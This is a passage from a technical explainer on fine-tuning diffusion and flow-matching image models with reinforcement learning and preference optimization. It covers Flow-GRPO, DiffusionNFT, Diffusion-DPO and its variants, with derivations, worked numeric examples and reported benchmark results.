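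The right-hand side is the rate at which the density would change if every sample drifted toward regions of lower density with velocity $-\frac{\sigma_t^2}{2}\nabla\log p_t$. Adding an equal drift in the opposite direction therefore cancels the noise's effect on the density.

The quantity $\nabla\log p_t$, called the score, points toward regions where samples are denser. A flow model does not output the score, but its velocity contains the same information. On the straight path $x_t=(1-t)x_0+t\epsilon$ with velocity $\epsilon-x_0$, the expression $x_t+(1-t)v_\theta$ is the network's estimate of the noise $\epsilon$. The score is this estimate divided by $-t$. Putting it all together gives a stochastic differential equation (SDE), which the sampler follows in steps of $\Delta t$ toward the data:

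$$x_{t-\Delta t}=x_t-\Big[v_\theta+\frac{\sigma_t^2}{2t}\big(x_t+(1-t)v_\theta\big)\Big]\Delta t+\sigma_t\sqrt{\Delta t}\;z,\qquad \sigma_t=a\sqrt{\frac{t}{1-t}}$$

Here $z$ is fresh standard Gaussian noise and $a$ sets the overall noise level. Individual paths now differ, but at every $t$ the samples have the same marginal distribution as under the ODE. This holds exactly only if the score is exact and the steps are infinitely small, but Liu and colleagues found 40-step images from the two samplers visually indistinguishable.

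The conversion works on a pretrained model without retraining. A text-to-speech project from about the same time instead had the network predict a mean and a variance for the velocity, which Liu and colleagues point out requires retraining the model.

A single number shows the size of the change. Take $t=0.5$, $x_t=1.0$, a velocity of 0.4, $a=0.7$ and a step of 0.1. The deterministic sampler moves to

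$$1.0-0.1\times0.4=0.96$$

For the random sampler, $\sigma_t=0.7\times\sqrt{0.5/0.5}=0.7$, and the noise estimate is $1.0+0.5\times0.4=1.2$. The correction is $0.49/(2\times0.5)\times1.2=0.588$, so the next state has

$$\text{mean}=1.0-0.1\times(0.4+0.588)\approx0.90,\qquad \text{standard deviation}=0.7\times\sqrt{0.1}\approx0.22$$

About two-thirds of the draws land between 0.68 and 1.12. The random part of the step is much larger than the deterministic movement of 0.04, so there are plenty of alternatives to compare during training.

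Each step is now a Gaussian draw, so the denoising decision process from DDPO applies again, with GRPO's group baseline and clipping. DPOK's closed-form KL penalty for a step carries over too, and in terms of the velocities it becomes

$$\mathrm{KL}=\frac{\Delta t}{2}\Big(\frac{\sigma_t(1-t)}{2t}+\frac{1}{\sigma_t}\Big)^2\|v_\theta-v_{\text{ref}}\|^2$$

In the example, if the two models' velocities differ by 0.1, the penalty is about 0.0016 before multiplication by its coefficient.

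The noise level $a$ affects how well training works. With $a=0.1$, the model explored too little and learned slowly. Learning sped up as $a$ increased to about 0.7, but a further increase to 1.0 made no difference. Much more noise than that ruined the images, so every reward was zero and training failed.

Flow-GRPO also saves time by taking only 10 denoising steps per image during training, while the finished model uses 40. The 10-step images have drifting colours and blurred details, but GRPO only compares the images in a group with each other. Using fewer steps made training more than four times as fast without lowering the final reward. Cutting further to 5 steps brought no consistent gain and sometimes slowed learning.

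### What Flow-GRPO achieved

Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium (SD3.5-M), an open flow-matching image model, on three tasks, generating a group of 24 images for each prompt. For GenEval, a detection program supplied the reward. If a prompt asked for four giraffes and the image showed three, the reward would be 0.75. For text rendering, the prompts asked for a sign with particular words, and the reward fell with the number of character edits needed to correct the text. The third task used PickScore, a reward model trained on people's choices between images.

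The GenEval score rose from 63% to 95%, and text accuracy from 59% to 92%. Within GenEval, the score for placing objects correctly relative to one another improved most, from 24% to 99%. GPT-4o, OpenAI's general model of the time, scored 84% overall, but it had not been trained on GenEval's scoring rules. Because the same program provided both the reward and the final score, the 95% shows that reinforcement learning can teach a flow model a well-defined skill, but is weaker evidence that the model's images improved in general.

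Some of the improvement carried over to prompts unlike those used in training. On object types missing from training, the GenEval score rose from 64% to 90%. A model trained to draw two, three or four objects succeeded 48% of the time when asked for five or six, up from 13%. On T2I-CompBench++, a separate test with quite different objects and relations, the score for two-dimensional positions rose from 0.29 to 0.54, while the score for textures fell from 0.73 to 0.72. Training with the KL penalty largely preserved general quality, but training without it damaged either quality or variety.

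An appendix compares Flow-GRPO with other ways of learning from the same groups of images. Supervised fine-tuning trained the model on the best image in each group, and reward-weighted regression used the whole group. Flow-DPO, a version of DPO for flow models, treated the best image as the winner and the worst as the loser. Each method had an offline version, in which the original model generated all the images, and an online version, which updated the generating model every 40 training steps.

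Flow-GRPO beat all the other methods by a wide margin on both PickScore and GenEval. Online DPO came second and did better than its offline version. Supervised fine-tuning also improved over time, but reward-weighted regression did not, which matches the earlier experience with DDPO. Flow-GRPO's developers ran this comparison and may have tuned the other methods less, though they did search over $\beta$ for online DPO and found that very small values could make it collapse.

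### Keeping the deterministic sampler

The noisy sampler generally restricts training to simple first-order solvers, whereas an ODE can use higher-order solvers that reach good images in fewer steps. *Neighbor GRPO* (He, Feng and colleagues, 2025) avoids the noise by using nearby deterministic paths in place of random draws. When the sampler is noisy, as in DDPO, each update pulls the predicted next state toward random draws that led to good images and away from the rest. The draws serve only as reference points, so deterministic paths can replace them.

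Neighbor GRPO creates these paths by varying the starting noise slightly:

$$\epsilon^{(i)}=\sqrt{1-s^2}\;\epsilon^*+s\,\delta^{(i)}$$

All the paths share $\epsilon^*$, and $\delta^{(i)}$ is different for each. The square root keeps the total variance at 1, so every mixture is still valid starting noise. The ODE then carries each one to a finished image. One path serves as the anchor, and an artificial policy assigns a probability to jumping from the anchor to each path $i$ in the group at time $t$:

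$$\pi_\theta(i)=\frac{\exp(-\|x_t^{(i)}-x_t^{\theta}\|^2)}{\sum_k\exp(-\|x_t^{(k)}-x_t^{\theta}\|^2)}$$

Suppose a group contains the anchor path and two others, at squared distances of 1 and 2 from it. The probabilities are then 67% for staying on the anchor and 24% and 9% for jumping to the other two. GRPO can use these probabilities in its ratio. The update moves the anchor toward paths that produced good images and away from those that produced bad ones.

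Only the anchor $x_t^\theta$ depends on the parameters being trained, so one pass through the network provides an update from the whole group. In experiments by He and colleagues, Neighbor GRPO used four anchors for each group of 12 images. An iteration on FLUX.1-dev, a larger open flow model, took 45 seconds. With the same number of sampling and updated steps, a fast version of MixGRPO, which adds noise on only some of the steps, took 129 seconds. In a study, 46 participants preferred Neighbor GRPO's images to those of two noise-based methods in 72% and 61% of comparisons.

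This method lacks a real step probability. The model never makes the jumps, so the ratio describes a policy that exists only during training and only approximately matches the ODE's distribution. Exploration also has to stay local. With $s=1$, the starting points have nothing in common, and the trained model did worse on quality measures outside its reward than with $s=0.3$.

### Training on freshly noised images

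DiffusionNFT sidesteps the problem more completely, because its update needs no step probabilities. Zheng and colleagues subtract the average reward for the prompt before rescaling, so an average image gets a score $r$ of 0.5. The two-part loss for a freshly noised image is

$$r\,\|v^+_\theta-v\|^2+(1-r)\,\|v^-_\theta-v\|^2,\qquad v^{\pm}_\theta=v_{\text{old}}\pm\beta\,(v_\theta-v_{\text{old}})$$

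Here $v=\epsilon-x_0$ is the usual training target, $v_{\text{old}}$ is the velocity predicted by the model that generated the image, and $\beta$ controls the size of the change (it is not a KL coefficient). The two predictions $v^+_\theta$ and $v^-_\theta$ lie on opposite sides of the old one. When fitting a bad image moves $v^-_\theta$ toward the target, the trained velocity $v_\theta$ moves away from the target.

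For a single noisy image, the minimum is at

$$v_\theta=v_{\text{old}}+\frac{2r-1}{\beta}\,(v-v_{\text{old}})$$

With $\beta=1$, an old velocity of 0.4 and a target of 0.5, a perfect image ($r=1$) moves the velocity to 0.5, an image with $r=0.8$ moves it to 0.46, and the worst image ($r=0$) moves it to 0.3. An average image leaves it unchanged. Averaged over many images, these changes shift the velocity away from the model's worse outputs and toward its better ones. *MeanFlowNFT* (2026) extends the method to generators that predict the average velocity over a time interval instead of the velocity at one moment.

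*Advantage Weighted Matching* (Xue, Ge et al., 2025) explains why training on freshly noised images might be faster. It proves that, ignoring the error from taking finite steps, maximizing the likelihood of DDPO's steps is equivalent to ordinary denoising training with a noisier target. In pretraining, the network at time $t$ learns from the clean image $x_0$, whereas in DDPO it learns from the next state on the path, which still contains noise. Both targets have the same average, so they lead to the same solution, but the noisy one varies more.

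At $t=0.5$ on the straight path, a score target has a typical size of 2.0 per dimension when computed from the clean image, 2.7 when computed from a state 0.1 closer to the data, and 7.2 when computed from a state only 0.01 closer. Xue and colleagues pretrained models on two small image datasets and found that the noisy targets slowed learning, as predicted.

Their method, Advantage Weighted Matching (AWM), therefore uses the pretraining loss and multiplies it by the advantage:

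$$A(x_0,c)\,\|v_\theta(x_t,t,c)-(\epsilon-x_0)\|^2$$

This resembles reward-weighted regression, except that the weight can be negative, so the model also moves away from bad images. Xue and colleagues report training about 7 to 35 times as fast as Flow-GRPO, depending on the task and model.

AWM and DiffusionNFT both lack the exact step probabilities that make DDPO's gradient unbiased. The equivalence behind AWM holds only when the model being trained matches the one that generated the images. DiffusionNFT's guarantee assumes unlimited data and a network that can represent any velocity field. Both methods also keep updating the model that generates the images, and small changes can add up to a large drift from the original model.

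*Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* compares the methods on SD3.5-M. The table gives its results after training on text rendering. ImageReward, which was not part of the reward, measures general preference on other prompts.

| Model | Text accuracy | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|
| Original SD3.5-M | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| Flow-GRPO with KL penalty | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| AWM with guidance | 0.96 | 0.96 |
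| AWM without guidance | 0.97 | −0.64 |
| DiffusionNFT | 0.97 | −0.81 |

Models trained with DiffusionNFT or unguided AWM learned to render text but lost much of their general quality. Classifier-free guidance prevented this loss for AWM, so training on noised images does not necessarily cause it, though the guided images looked over-saturated. The developers of a competing method ran AWM and DiffusionNFT themselves for this comparison. Zheng and colleagues recommend training on several rewards together, but this test used only text accuracy.

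### Reusing old samples

Flow-GRPO discards every image after using it for an update. *OP-GRPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps the noisy sampler but stores some of the best denoising paths. When a stored prompt comes up again, its old path takes one place in the group and the current model generates the rest. This especially helps on hard tasks, where good images may be rare.

The difficulty is that an older model produced the stored path. If the usual ratio compares the new model with that older one, it often falls outside the clipping range, and in their tests clipping discarded more than 40% of the stored samples. Zhang and colleagues instead compare the new model with the current round's starting model at each step, as usual, and multiply the whole objective by a single correction for the path:

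$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{p_{\text{current}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)}{p_{\text{stored}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)}$$

This reduced the share of stored samples that were clipped to 11.8%. The correction accounts for a path's age but not for how the buffer favours high-reward paths, so some bias probably remains.

The last denoising steps cause another problem because they add very little noise. Suppose an update moves a step's mean by 0.01. A sample at the old mean loses about 0.001 in log-probability if the standard deviation is 0.22, but 0.5 if it is 0.01. A few such steps can dominate the product, so OP-GRPO cuts off the end of each stored path and has the current model generate it again.

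On three image tasks, OP-GRPO matched Flow-GRPO's final performance in an average of 34.2% of the training steps, and it ended slightly higher. In a test on text in video, it needed 30.1% of the training time. However, training diverged without the path correction and became unstable when the final steps were kept. Stored samples helped only a little when they made up 5% of the data. At 25%, they sped up learning but sometimes made it unstable or caused it to diverge.

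### Training with noise and sampling without it

Flow-GRPO trains with a noisy sampler, but users will usually run the finished model with the deterministic one. Reward training breaks the equivalence between the two samplers, as it does in DDPO. The correction in the noisy sampler cancels the noise only if the network's output still corresponds to the score of the images at each intermediate time. Training rewards the finished images and does nothing to preserve this correspondence.

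Sheng and colleagues, whose DDPO test showed that the deterministic sampler kept most of the improvement, also studied the difference mathematically. In simple one-dimensional models with Gaussian data and a reward for moving the average to 1, the gap in reward between the samplers shrinks toward zero as the denoising process gets longer. For general models, they prove an upper bound:

$$\text{reward gap}\le L\,C\,\max(\eta,\eta^2)\,\sqrt{1+A}$$

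Here $\eta$ is the noise level, with 1 as the usual amount and 0 for a deterministic sampler. $L$ measures how sharply the reward can change between similar images, $C$ depends on the noise schedule and the smoothness of the network, and $A$ is an upper limit on the size of the network's output. The bound allows a larger gap as the noise increases. But its constants are hard to determine for a large image model, so the experiments are a better guide to how large the gap is in practice.

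In a longer DDPO run, Sheng and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion v1.5 on PickScore with $\eta=1.2$. Before training, the noisy sampler scored 0.16 higher on ImageReward than the deterministic one. Theory predicts no difference at that point, so the gap must come from finite sampling steps and network errors. It fell to 0.006 after 1,200 training steps. The PickScore gap showed no such clear trend and stayed between 0.09 and 0.18, which is small for scores of about 21. At step 1,476 the rewards collapsed, and the gaps jumped to 0.56 on ImageReward and 0.91 on PickScore.

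When Sheng and colleagues trained FLUX.1 with MixGRPO at the same noise level, the deterministic sampler consistently scored higher on ImageReward than the noisy mixed sampler used in training.

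## How can direct preference optimization work without a computable likelihood?

DPO needs neither fresh samples nor a noisy sampler, so it avoids most of the difficulties that DDPO and Flow-GRPO have to solve. But its loss contains the log-probability of a finished output under two models, which is impractical to compute for a diffusion model. Diffusion-DPO, which Bram Wallace and colleagues published in 2024, replaces these log-probabilities with denoising errors. Each training step takes a stored pair of images, adds noise to both, and measures how well the policy and the reference model predict that noise.

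### From finished images to one denoising step

The derivation begins by rewriting the RLHF objective for denoising paths, whose probabilities are easy to compute:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{p_\theta}\big[R(x_{0:T},c)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x_{0:T}\mid c)\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}(x_{0:T}\mid c)\big)$$

The reward $R$ is now defined on a whole path from noise to image. The first approximation is the penalty, which is the same upper bound that DPOK uses.

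The same algebra as in DPO for text then gives the reward in terms of the policy:

$$R(x_{0:T},c)=\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x_{0:T}\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_{0:T}\mid c)}+\beta\log Z(c)$$

The people who labelled the data saw only finished images. The derivation therefore scores an image by the average reward of all the paths that could have produced it, and puts the two scores into the Bradley-Terry formula. Both images have the same prompt, so $\beta\log Z(c)$ cancels. The starting noise has the same distribution under both models and cancels too, which leaves a sum over denoising steps:

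$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(h_t^w-h_t^l\big)\Big]\Big),\qquad h_t=\log\frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)}$$

The expectation is over the policy's own paths that end at the two stored images. This loss is still impractical because it requires every step of both paths, and there is no efficient way to sample paths that end at exactly a given image.

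Jensen's inequality removes the need for every step. A sum of $T$ terms equals $T$ times their average over a random timestep. Since $-\log\sigma$ is a convex function, the loss at an average margin is never more than the average of the losses at the separate margins. Moving the average over $t$ and $x_t$ outside the logarithm therefore gives an upper bound:

$$\mathcal{L}\le\mathbb{E}_{t,\,x_t}\Big[-\log\sigma\big(\beta T\,(\bar h_t^w-\bar h_t^l)\big)\Big]$$

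Here $\bar h_t$ is the step's log-ratio averaged over the next state $x_{t-1}$, with $x_t$ held fixed. This bound is the second approximation, and it allows training to sample one timestep per pair. Suppose the scaled margin is 2 at one timestep and −1 at another. The loss at their average of 0.5 is 0.47, but the average of the two losses is 0.72, most of which comes from the timestep where the policy ranks the pair wrongly.

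The third approximation replaces the unknown paths with forward noising, which creates $x_t$ directly by mixing a stored image with fresh noise $\epsilon$, as in pretraining. A perfectly trained diffusion model would give the same distribution of noisy images, but real models are imperfect and preference training changes them further. After this replacement, the loss is no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound on the original loss.

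The forward process also gives the distribution of $x_{t-1}$ when both $x_0$ and $x_t$ are known. It is a Gaussian, so $\bar h_t$ reduces to a comparison of squared errors:

$$\bar h_t=-\omega_t\,\delta_t,\qquad \delta_t=\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\|^2-\|\epsilon-\epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t,t,c)\|^2$$

The positive weight $\omega_t$ comes from the noise schedule. A negative $\delta_t$ means that the policy denoises the image better than the reference model does, and a positive one means that it does so worse. The Diffusion-DPO loss is then

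$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Diffusion-DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(-\beta T\omega_t\,(\delta_t^w-\delta_t^l)\big)\Big]$$

Researchers often make a fourth approximation by treating $\omega_t$ as a constant, which merges all the factors into one number, $k=\beta T\omega$ (Wang, Ermon and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond Pairwise Preferences*). For a flow-matching model, the error in the predicted velocity replaces the error in the predicted noise, so the method still works when the sampler is deterministic.

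Denoising error can stand in for likelihood because the weighted errors, summed over all timesteps, make up the part of the ELBO that training can change. The quantity $-\delta_t$ therefore estimates how much the model's ELBO exceeds the reference model's. But because both ELBOs are lower bounds, their difference can be larger or smaller than the true log-ratio.

### A wider gap without a better winner

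Suppose both images in a pair start with a denoising error of 0.10, and $k$ is 10. The margin is 0 and the loss is 0.69. After some training, the winner's error is 0.12 and the loser's is 0.20, so $\delta^w=0.02$ and $\delta^l=0.10$. The new margin is

$$-10\times(0.02-0.10)=0.8$$

and the loss falls to 0.37, although the policy now models the preferred image worse than before. If the winner's error had fallen to 0.08 and the loser's had risen to 0.16, the loss would also be 0.37. In practice $k$ is often in the thousands and the changes in error are much smaller. At $k=2{,}000$, a gap of 0.0004 gives the same margin.

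DPO for text also depends only on the gap between the winner and the loser. With denoising errors, that gap can easily widen through a rise in the loser's error instead of a fall in the winner's, because a squared error cannot fall below zero but can rise without limit. The two images also share a prompt and often look alike, so an update that worsens the network's prediction for the loser tends to worsen it for the winner too.

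In *Diffusion-SDPO*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tracked the winner's and loser's errors while training Stable Diffusion v1.5. The gap between them widened as intended, but both errors rose. In longer runs, scores from two reward models improved early and then levelled off or fell, and the images developed over-saturated colours and texture artifacts.

The same thing happened with a 14-billion-parameter video model that Du, Gong and colleagues (2025) trained for *Reg-DPO*. Both errors rose sharply, and the videos eventually dissolved into grid-like blurs. Du and colleagues partly blame the logistic function. Each pair's gradient is weighted by $k\,\sigma(-\text{margin})$, which shrinks toward zero as the margin grows. At a margin of 8, the weight is 0.07% of its starting value. The model can quickly reach a low loss even as both errors rise, and little gradient then remains to bring the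 winner's error back down.

Diffusion-DPO still helps if training stops early enough. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment*, scored the published Diffusion-DPO checkpoints on prompts from Pick-a-Pic, a large public set of human choices between images. Diffusion-DPO raised the ImageReward score from −0.15 to 0.08 on SD1.5 and from 0.51 to 0.76 on SDXL, a larger successor. But supervised fine-tuning on the preferred images alone raised SD1.5's score to 0.50, and it also beat Diffusion-DPO on the four other automatic measures. On SDXL, Diffusion-DPO beat supervised fine-tuning on all five measures.

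The origin of the data probably explains this reversal. The Pick-a-Pic images came from an early version of SDXL and a fine-tuned version of SD1.5, so the original SD1.5 would learn a good deal even from imitating them, while SDXL has less to learn that way. This matters for judging any repair, because a method that mostly imitates the preferred images will look very good on SD1.5.

### Protecting the winner

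Diffusion-SDPO multiplies the loser's part of the gradient by a factor $\lambda$, chosen so that a small update does not raise the winner's error. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two errors with respect to the network's weights. A step of size $\eta$ along $-(g_w-\lambda g_l)$ changes the winner's error by approximately

$$-\eta\,\big(\|g_w\|^2-\lambda\,g_w\cdot g_l\big)$$

If $g_w\cdot g_l$ is zero or negative, pushing away from the loser does the winner no harm. If it is positive, the winner is safe as long as

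$$\lambda\le\frac{\|g_w\|^2}{g_w\cdot g_l}$$

In a network with two weights, where the winner's error has gradient $g_w=(1,0)$ and the loser's has gradient $g_l=(2,1)$, ordinary DPO ($\lambda=1$) moves the weights by $\eta\,(1,1)$ and raises the winner's error by $\eta$. The largest $\lambda$ that doesn't raise the winner's error is $0.5$. It moves the weights by $\eta\,(0,0.5)$, which leaves the winner's error unchanged and still raises the loser's by $0.5\eta$.

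Computing both full gradients for every pair would take a lot of computation, so Fu and colleagues use the gradients with respect to the network's output, which training already computes. They multiply the resulting limit by $1-\mu$ to allow for the mismatch, and cap $\lambda$ at 1. On one graphics processor, a training step took 184 seconds with this safeguard and 183 without it. The version with full gradients took 314 seconds and scored almost the same.

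The table shows the average ImageReward scores from Fu and colleagues on the 400 or so test prompts of HPS v2, another preference benchmark.

| Model | SD1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.05 | 0.90 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on winners | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 0.17 | 1.02 |
| Diffusion-DPO with safeguard | 0.62 | 1.03 |

The large gain on SD1.5 only brings DPO up to about the level of supervised fine-tuning. The setting there was $\mu=0.9$, which removes most of the push away from the loser whenever the two gradients point the same way, so the method may have been close to imitation. SDXL is a better test of whether the safeguard adds anything beyond imitation, and the gain there is small. The gain was clearer on Ovis-U1, a newer model that both generates and edits images. Ordinary DPO raised its score on an editing benchmark only from 6.42 to 6.43, while the safeguarded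 version reached 6.60. All these scores are automatic, and PickScore, one of the reward models in the wider comparison, was trained on Pick-a-Pic itself.

The guarantee holds only for very small steps, and using output gradients weakens it further. Fu and colleagues acknowledge both limits and rely on a well-chosen $\mu$ to make up for them.

Reg-DPO takes a simpler route and adds the winner's denoising error to the loss as a supervised term:

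$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Reg-DPO}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{Diffusion-DPO}}+r\,\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t^w,t,c)\|^2$$

For the flow model in Du and colleagues' experiments, this is a velocity error. By default, they set $r$ equal to the current weight on the preference gradient. The winner's gradient then counts twice as much as the loser's, so the update points in the same direction as a safeguard with $\lambda$ fixed at 0.5. In the example with two weights, this is just enough to keep the winner's error from rising. With $g_l=(3,1)$, however, the limit on $\lambda$ would be one-third, so the fixed ratio would let the error rise.

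Du and colleagues tried different values of $r$. Small values made the collapse less severe, and values above roughly the default brought the winner's error below the reference model's. Increasing $r$ further made little difference.

The Reg-DPO evaluation also included human comparisons of videos, which are rare in this area. In each of 495 test cases, the task was to animate a still picture of a person. For visual quality, raters preferred Reg-DPO to ordinary DPO in 262 cases, preferred DPO in 129, and saw no difference in 104. They preferred Reg-DPO to supervised fine-tuning by 258 to 142, with 95 ties. On a second, more varied dataset, Reg-DPO's lead over DPO was narrower, at 169 to 99 with 232 ties.

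Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate good videos, made its output more static in these experiments. The score on an automatic measure of motion fell from 0.52 to 0.47 on the first dataset and from 0.68 to 0.59 on the second. Reg-DPO scored 0.54 and 0.67, so its comparison with losing videos seems to have counteracted this effect.

Du and colleagues built preference pairs without human choices, using real videos as winners and the model's own versions of them as losers. They had first tried human labelling, which took ten days for 9,788 pairs, and only 10.9% of those pairs showed a clear contrast with a good winner. With the same number of training pairs, ordinary DPO gave better results on the real-video pairs than on the human-labelled ones, by 217 cases to 95. The method works because real videos are still reliably better than generated ones, but it cannot teach a model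 which of two plausible styles people like.

### Objectives with a finite target

The logistic loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so it sets no target for the gap. Some researchers have replaced it with objectives that do.

Li and colleagues start from the difference between two directions of the KL divergence. They show that Diffusion-DPO approximately minimizes $\mathrm{KL}(p^*\|p_\theta)$, where $p^*$ is the ideal policy. This quantity is large if the model misses anything that $p^*$ favours, so a model that cannot match $p^*$ exactly tends to spread itself over everything. Their method, divergence minimization preference optimization (DMPO), minimizes the reverse, $\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta\|p^*)$, which is large if the model produces things that $p^*$ does not favour. For one pair, with $s=\sigma(\text{margin})$, the loss is

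$$s\log\frac{s}{1-\alpha}+(1-s)\log\frac{1-s}{\alpha}$$

The margin contains the same denoising errors as before. With $\alpha=0.01$, the loss reaches its minimum at a margin of $\log 99$, about 4.6, and rises beyond that.

In a small two-dimensional test, 60% of the preferred points came from one cluster and 40% from another. Diffusion-DPO spread its samples fairly evenly, while DMPO concentrated on the larger cluster. DMPO's approach gives sharper results, but if the clusters represented the tastes of two groups of people, the smaller group would be served less well.

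On the Pick-a-Pic prompts, DMPO raised ImageReward to 0.54 on SD1.5 and 0.86 on SDXL, compared with 0.08 and 0.76 for Diffusion-DPO. Human raters also preferred its SD1.5 images to those of every rival method. The advantage nearly disappeared on the newer SD3.5-M, where DMPO scored 1.25 and DPO 1.22. DMPO's theory assumes that the training images come from the reference model, but the Pick-a-Pic images do not.

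A finite target does not stop the winner's error from rising, because the DMPO loss still depends only on the margin. In the earlier example, where the winner's error rises to 0.12 and the loser's to 0.20, the loss falls from 1.61 to 0.82. Fu and colleagues observed the winner's error drifting upward under DMPO. They had to write their own implementation, which improved SD1.5 on the HPS v2 prompts by only about half as much as Li and colleagues report. Adding the safeguard raised the ImageReward score from 0.32 to 0.71.

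Diffusion LAIR, the method that Wang and colleagues propose, sets a target for each image separately. Pick-a-Pic often has several images for the same prompt, and LAIR uses up to a fixed number of them together. PickScore rates each one, a softmax turns the ratings into shares $p_i$ that add up to 1, and subtracting the average share gives a weight $w_i=p_i-1/N$. The loss for a list of $N$ images is

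$$-\sum_i w_i\,s_i+\frac{\gamma}{N}\sum_i s_i^2,\qquad s_i=-\omega\,\delta_i$$

Here $s_i$ measures how much better the policy denoises image $i$ than the reference model does. The minimum is at $s_i=Nw_i/(2\gamma)$. If three images have shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and $\gamma$ is 1.5, their targets are +0.27, −0.03 and −0.23. The policy should get better at denoising the best image by a specific amount, and worse at denoising the others.

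For a pair, the first sum still depends only on the gap, so the loss can fall at first even if both errors rise. The squared terms discourage this. With $\omega=1$, the squares of the example's changes, −0.02 and −0.10, sum to 0.0104. If the winner instead improves by 0.04 and the loser worsens by 0.04, the gap is the same but the squares sum to 0.0032, so the loss is lower.

On ImageReward, LAIR scored 0.84 with SD1.5 and 1.13 with SDXL, while Diffusion-DPO scored 0.31 and 1.08. On GenEval, LAIR raised SD1.5's score from 42% to 51%, while Diffusion-DPO raised it to 43%. LAIR raised SDXL's score from 55% to 59%, and Diffusion-DPO raised it to 57%.

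These comparisons change both the objective and the training signal, since LAIR learned from PickScore's ratings and the Diffusion-DPO checkpoints learned from human choices. An ablation on SD1.5 helps separate the two effects. When trained knowing only which image in each list was best, LAIR scored 0.78 on ImageReward, close to the 0.81 it reached with full ratings. Most of the benefit therefore came from knowing the best image, and the sizes of the rating gaps added a little. When trained knowing only the order of the images, LAIR scored 0.58, while an earlier ranking method reimplemented in the same framework scored 0.40, so the objective itself seems to help. But LAIR needs a reward model and inherits any faults that model has, whereas part of DPO's original appeal was that it didn't need one.

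### Preference as guidance

A different solution leaves the original model unchanged and applies preferences during sampling. Jiang, Wen and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance*, adapt classifier-free guidance to preferences. Their preference-guided diffusion (PGD) exaggerates the difference between the predictions of the reference model and of a model fine-tuned with DPO:

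$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_{\text{ref}}+w\,(\epsilon_{\text{DPO}}-\epsilon_{\text{ref}})$$

If the reference model predicts 0.40, the tuned model predicts 0.42 and $w$ is 5, the sampler uses 0.50. Because $w$ amplifies a small change, the tuned model needs only light training, which can stop before the model deteriorates. Image scores generally improved as $w$ increased to about 6 and then dropped.

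The contrastive version, cPGD, drops the DPO loss. It trains one copy of the model on winning images and another on losing images, each with the ordinary denoising loss, then adds $w(\epsilon_+-\epsilon_-)$ to the reference model's prediction during sampling. Because winners and losers are compared only during sampling, training cannot lower the loss by increasing the error on winners.

Jiang and colleagues measured how often each method's image beat the original model's, averaged over six reward models and two sets of prompts. On SDXL, Diffusion-DPO won 65.2% of comparisons, PGD 70.3% and cPGD 70.8%. On SD1.5, PGD won 63.7%, no better than Diffusion-DPO's 63.8%, while cPGD won 68.8%. When SDXL was trained on HPDv3, a newer preference dataset, its ImageReward scores were 0.92 with Diffusion-DPO, 1.06 with PGD and 1.14 with cPGD.

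PGD doubles the time needed to generate an image because every step requires predictions from two models, and the cPGD formula requires three. Jiang and colleagues trained a single model to reproduce cPGD's combined predictions, and it still outperformed the other methods they compared. PGD can also improve models that already have preference training. Applying it to the DPO-tuned SDXL raised the win rate from 65.2% to 74.8%.

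### Training without a sampling loop

Diffusion-DPO saves computation mainly by never generating images during training. Each pair requires four network predictions at one timestep, one each from the policy and the reference model for each image, while DDPO needs 100 predictions just to generate one image. Different machines can also process different pairs without waiting for new samples or scores.

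Training can still take a lot of compute. Fu and colleagues trained for 2,000 steps with 2,048 pairs per step, which required about 16 million predictions. That is roughly three times as many as a typical DDPO run used for sampling, though Pick-a-Pic covers far more prompts, about 59,000. LAIR needed about 140 GPU hours on SDXL, and Wang and colleagues cite up to nearly five times as many for Diffusion-DPO.

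The drawback is that the model never gets feedback on its current output. If it develops a new fault, such as over-saturated colours, the stored pairs may contain no example of it, so training may not correct it. The loss can keep falling while the images get worse, as happened in both the image and video experiments, so someone has to generate test images regularly and decide when to stop training.

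Collecting new pairs during training should help, and online DPO beat the offline version in the Flow-GRPO comparison. The evidence from SPO, a partly online method that trains extra reward models during DPO, is less consistent. In tests by Jiang and colleagues, SPO's SDXL checkpoint won 76.9% of comparisons with the original model, while Diffusion-DPO's won 65.2%. But the SPO checkpoint won only about a third of comparisons on CLIP, which measures how well an image matches its prompt. On SD1.5, SPO did slightly worse than Diffusion-DPO overall, winning 61.0% to Diffusion-DPO's 63.8%.

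## Which part of the generation process should get the credit?

DDPO and Flow-GRPO score only the finished image and give every denoising step the same credit for it. Diffusion-DPO likewise uses the same preference label for a pair of images at whichever timestep it samples. If a good image took ten steps, its score doesn't show whether the second step helped or later steps made up for a mistake. Reinforcement-learning researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

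Language models have the same problem, but a person can often tell from the first half of an answer whether the argument is sound so far. Halfway through denoising, the image is still very noisy, and most reward models are trained to judge only clean images.

Since uniform credit still gives the correct gradient on average, finer credit should mainly make training faster and more stable.

### Layout first, detail later

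Early and late steps do different work. Savani, Kveton and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models*, explain this with spatial frequency $k$, which measures how fine a pattern in the image is. Natural images have most of their power at low frequencies, while noise is equally strong at all of them. On the straight path of a flow model, the signal-to-noise ratio is

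$$\mathrm{SNR}_t(k)=\Big(\frac{1-t}{t}\Big)^2\frac{1}{|k|^{\alpha}}$$

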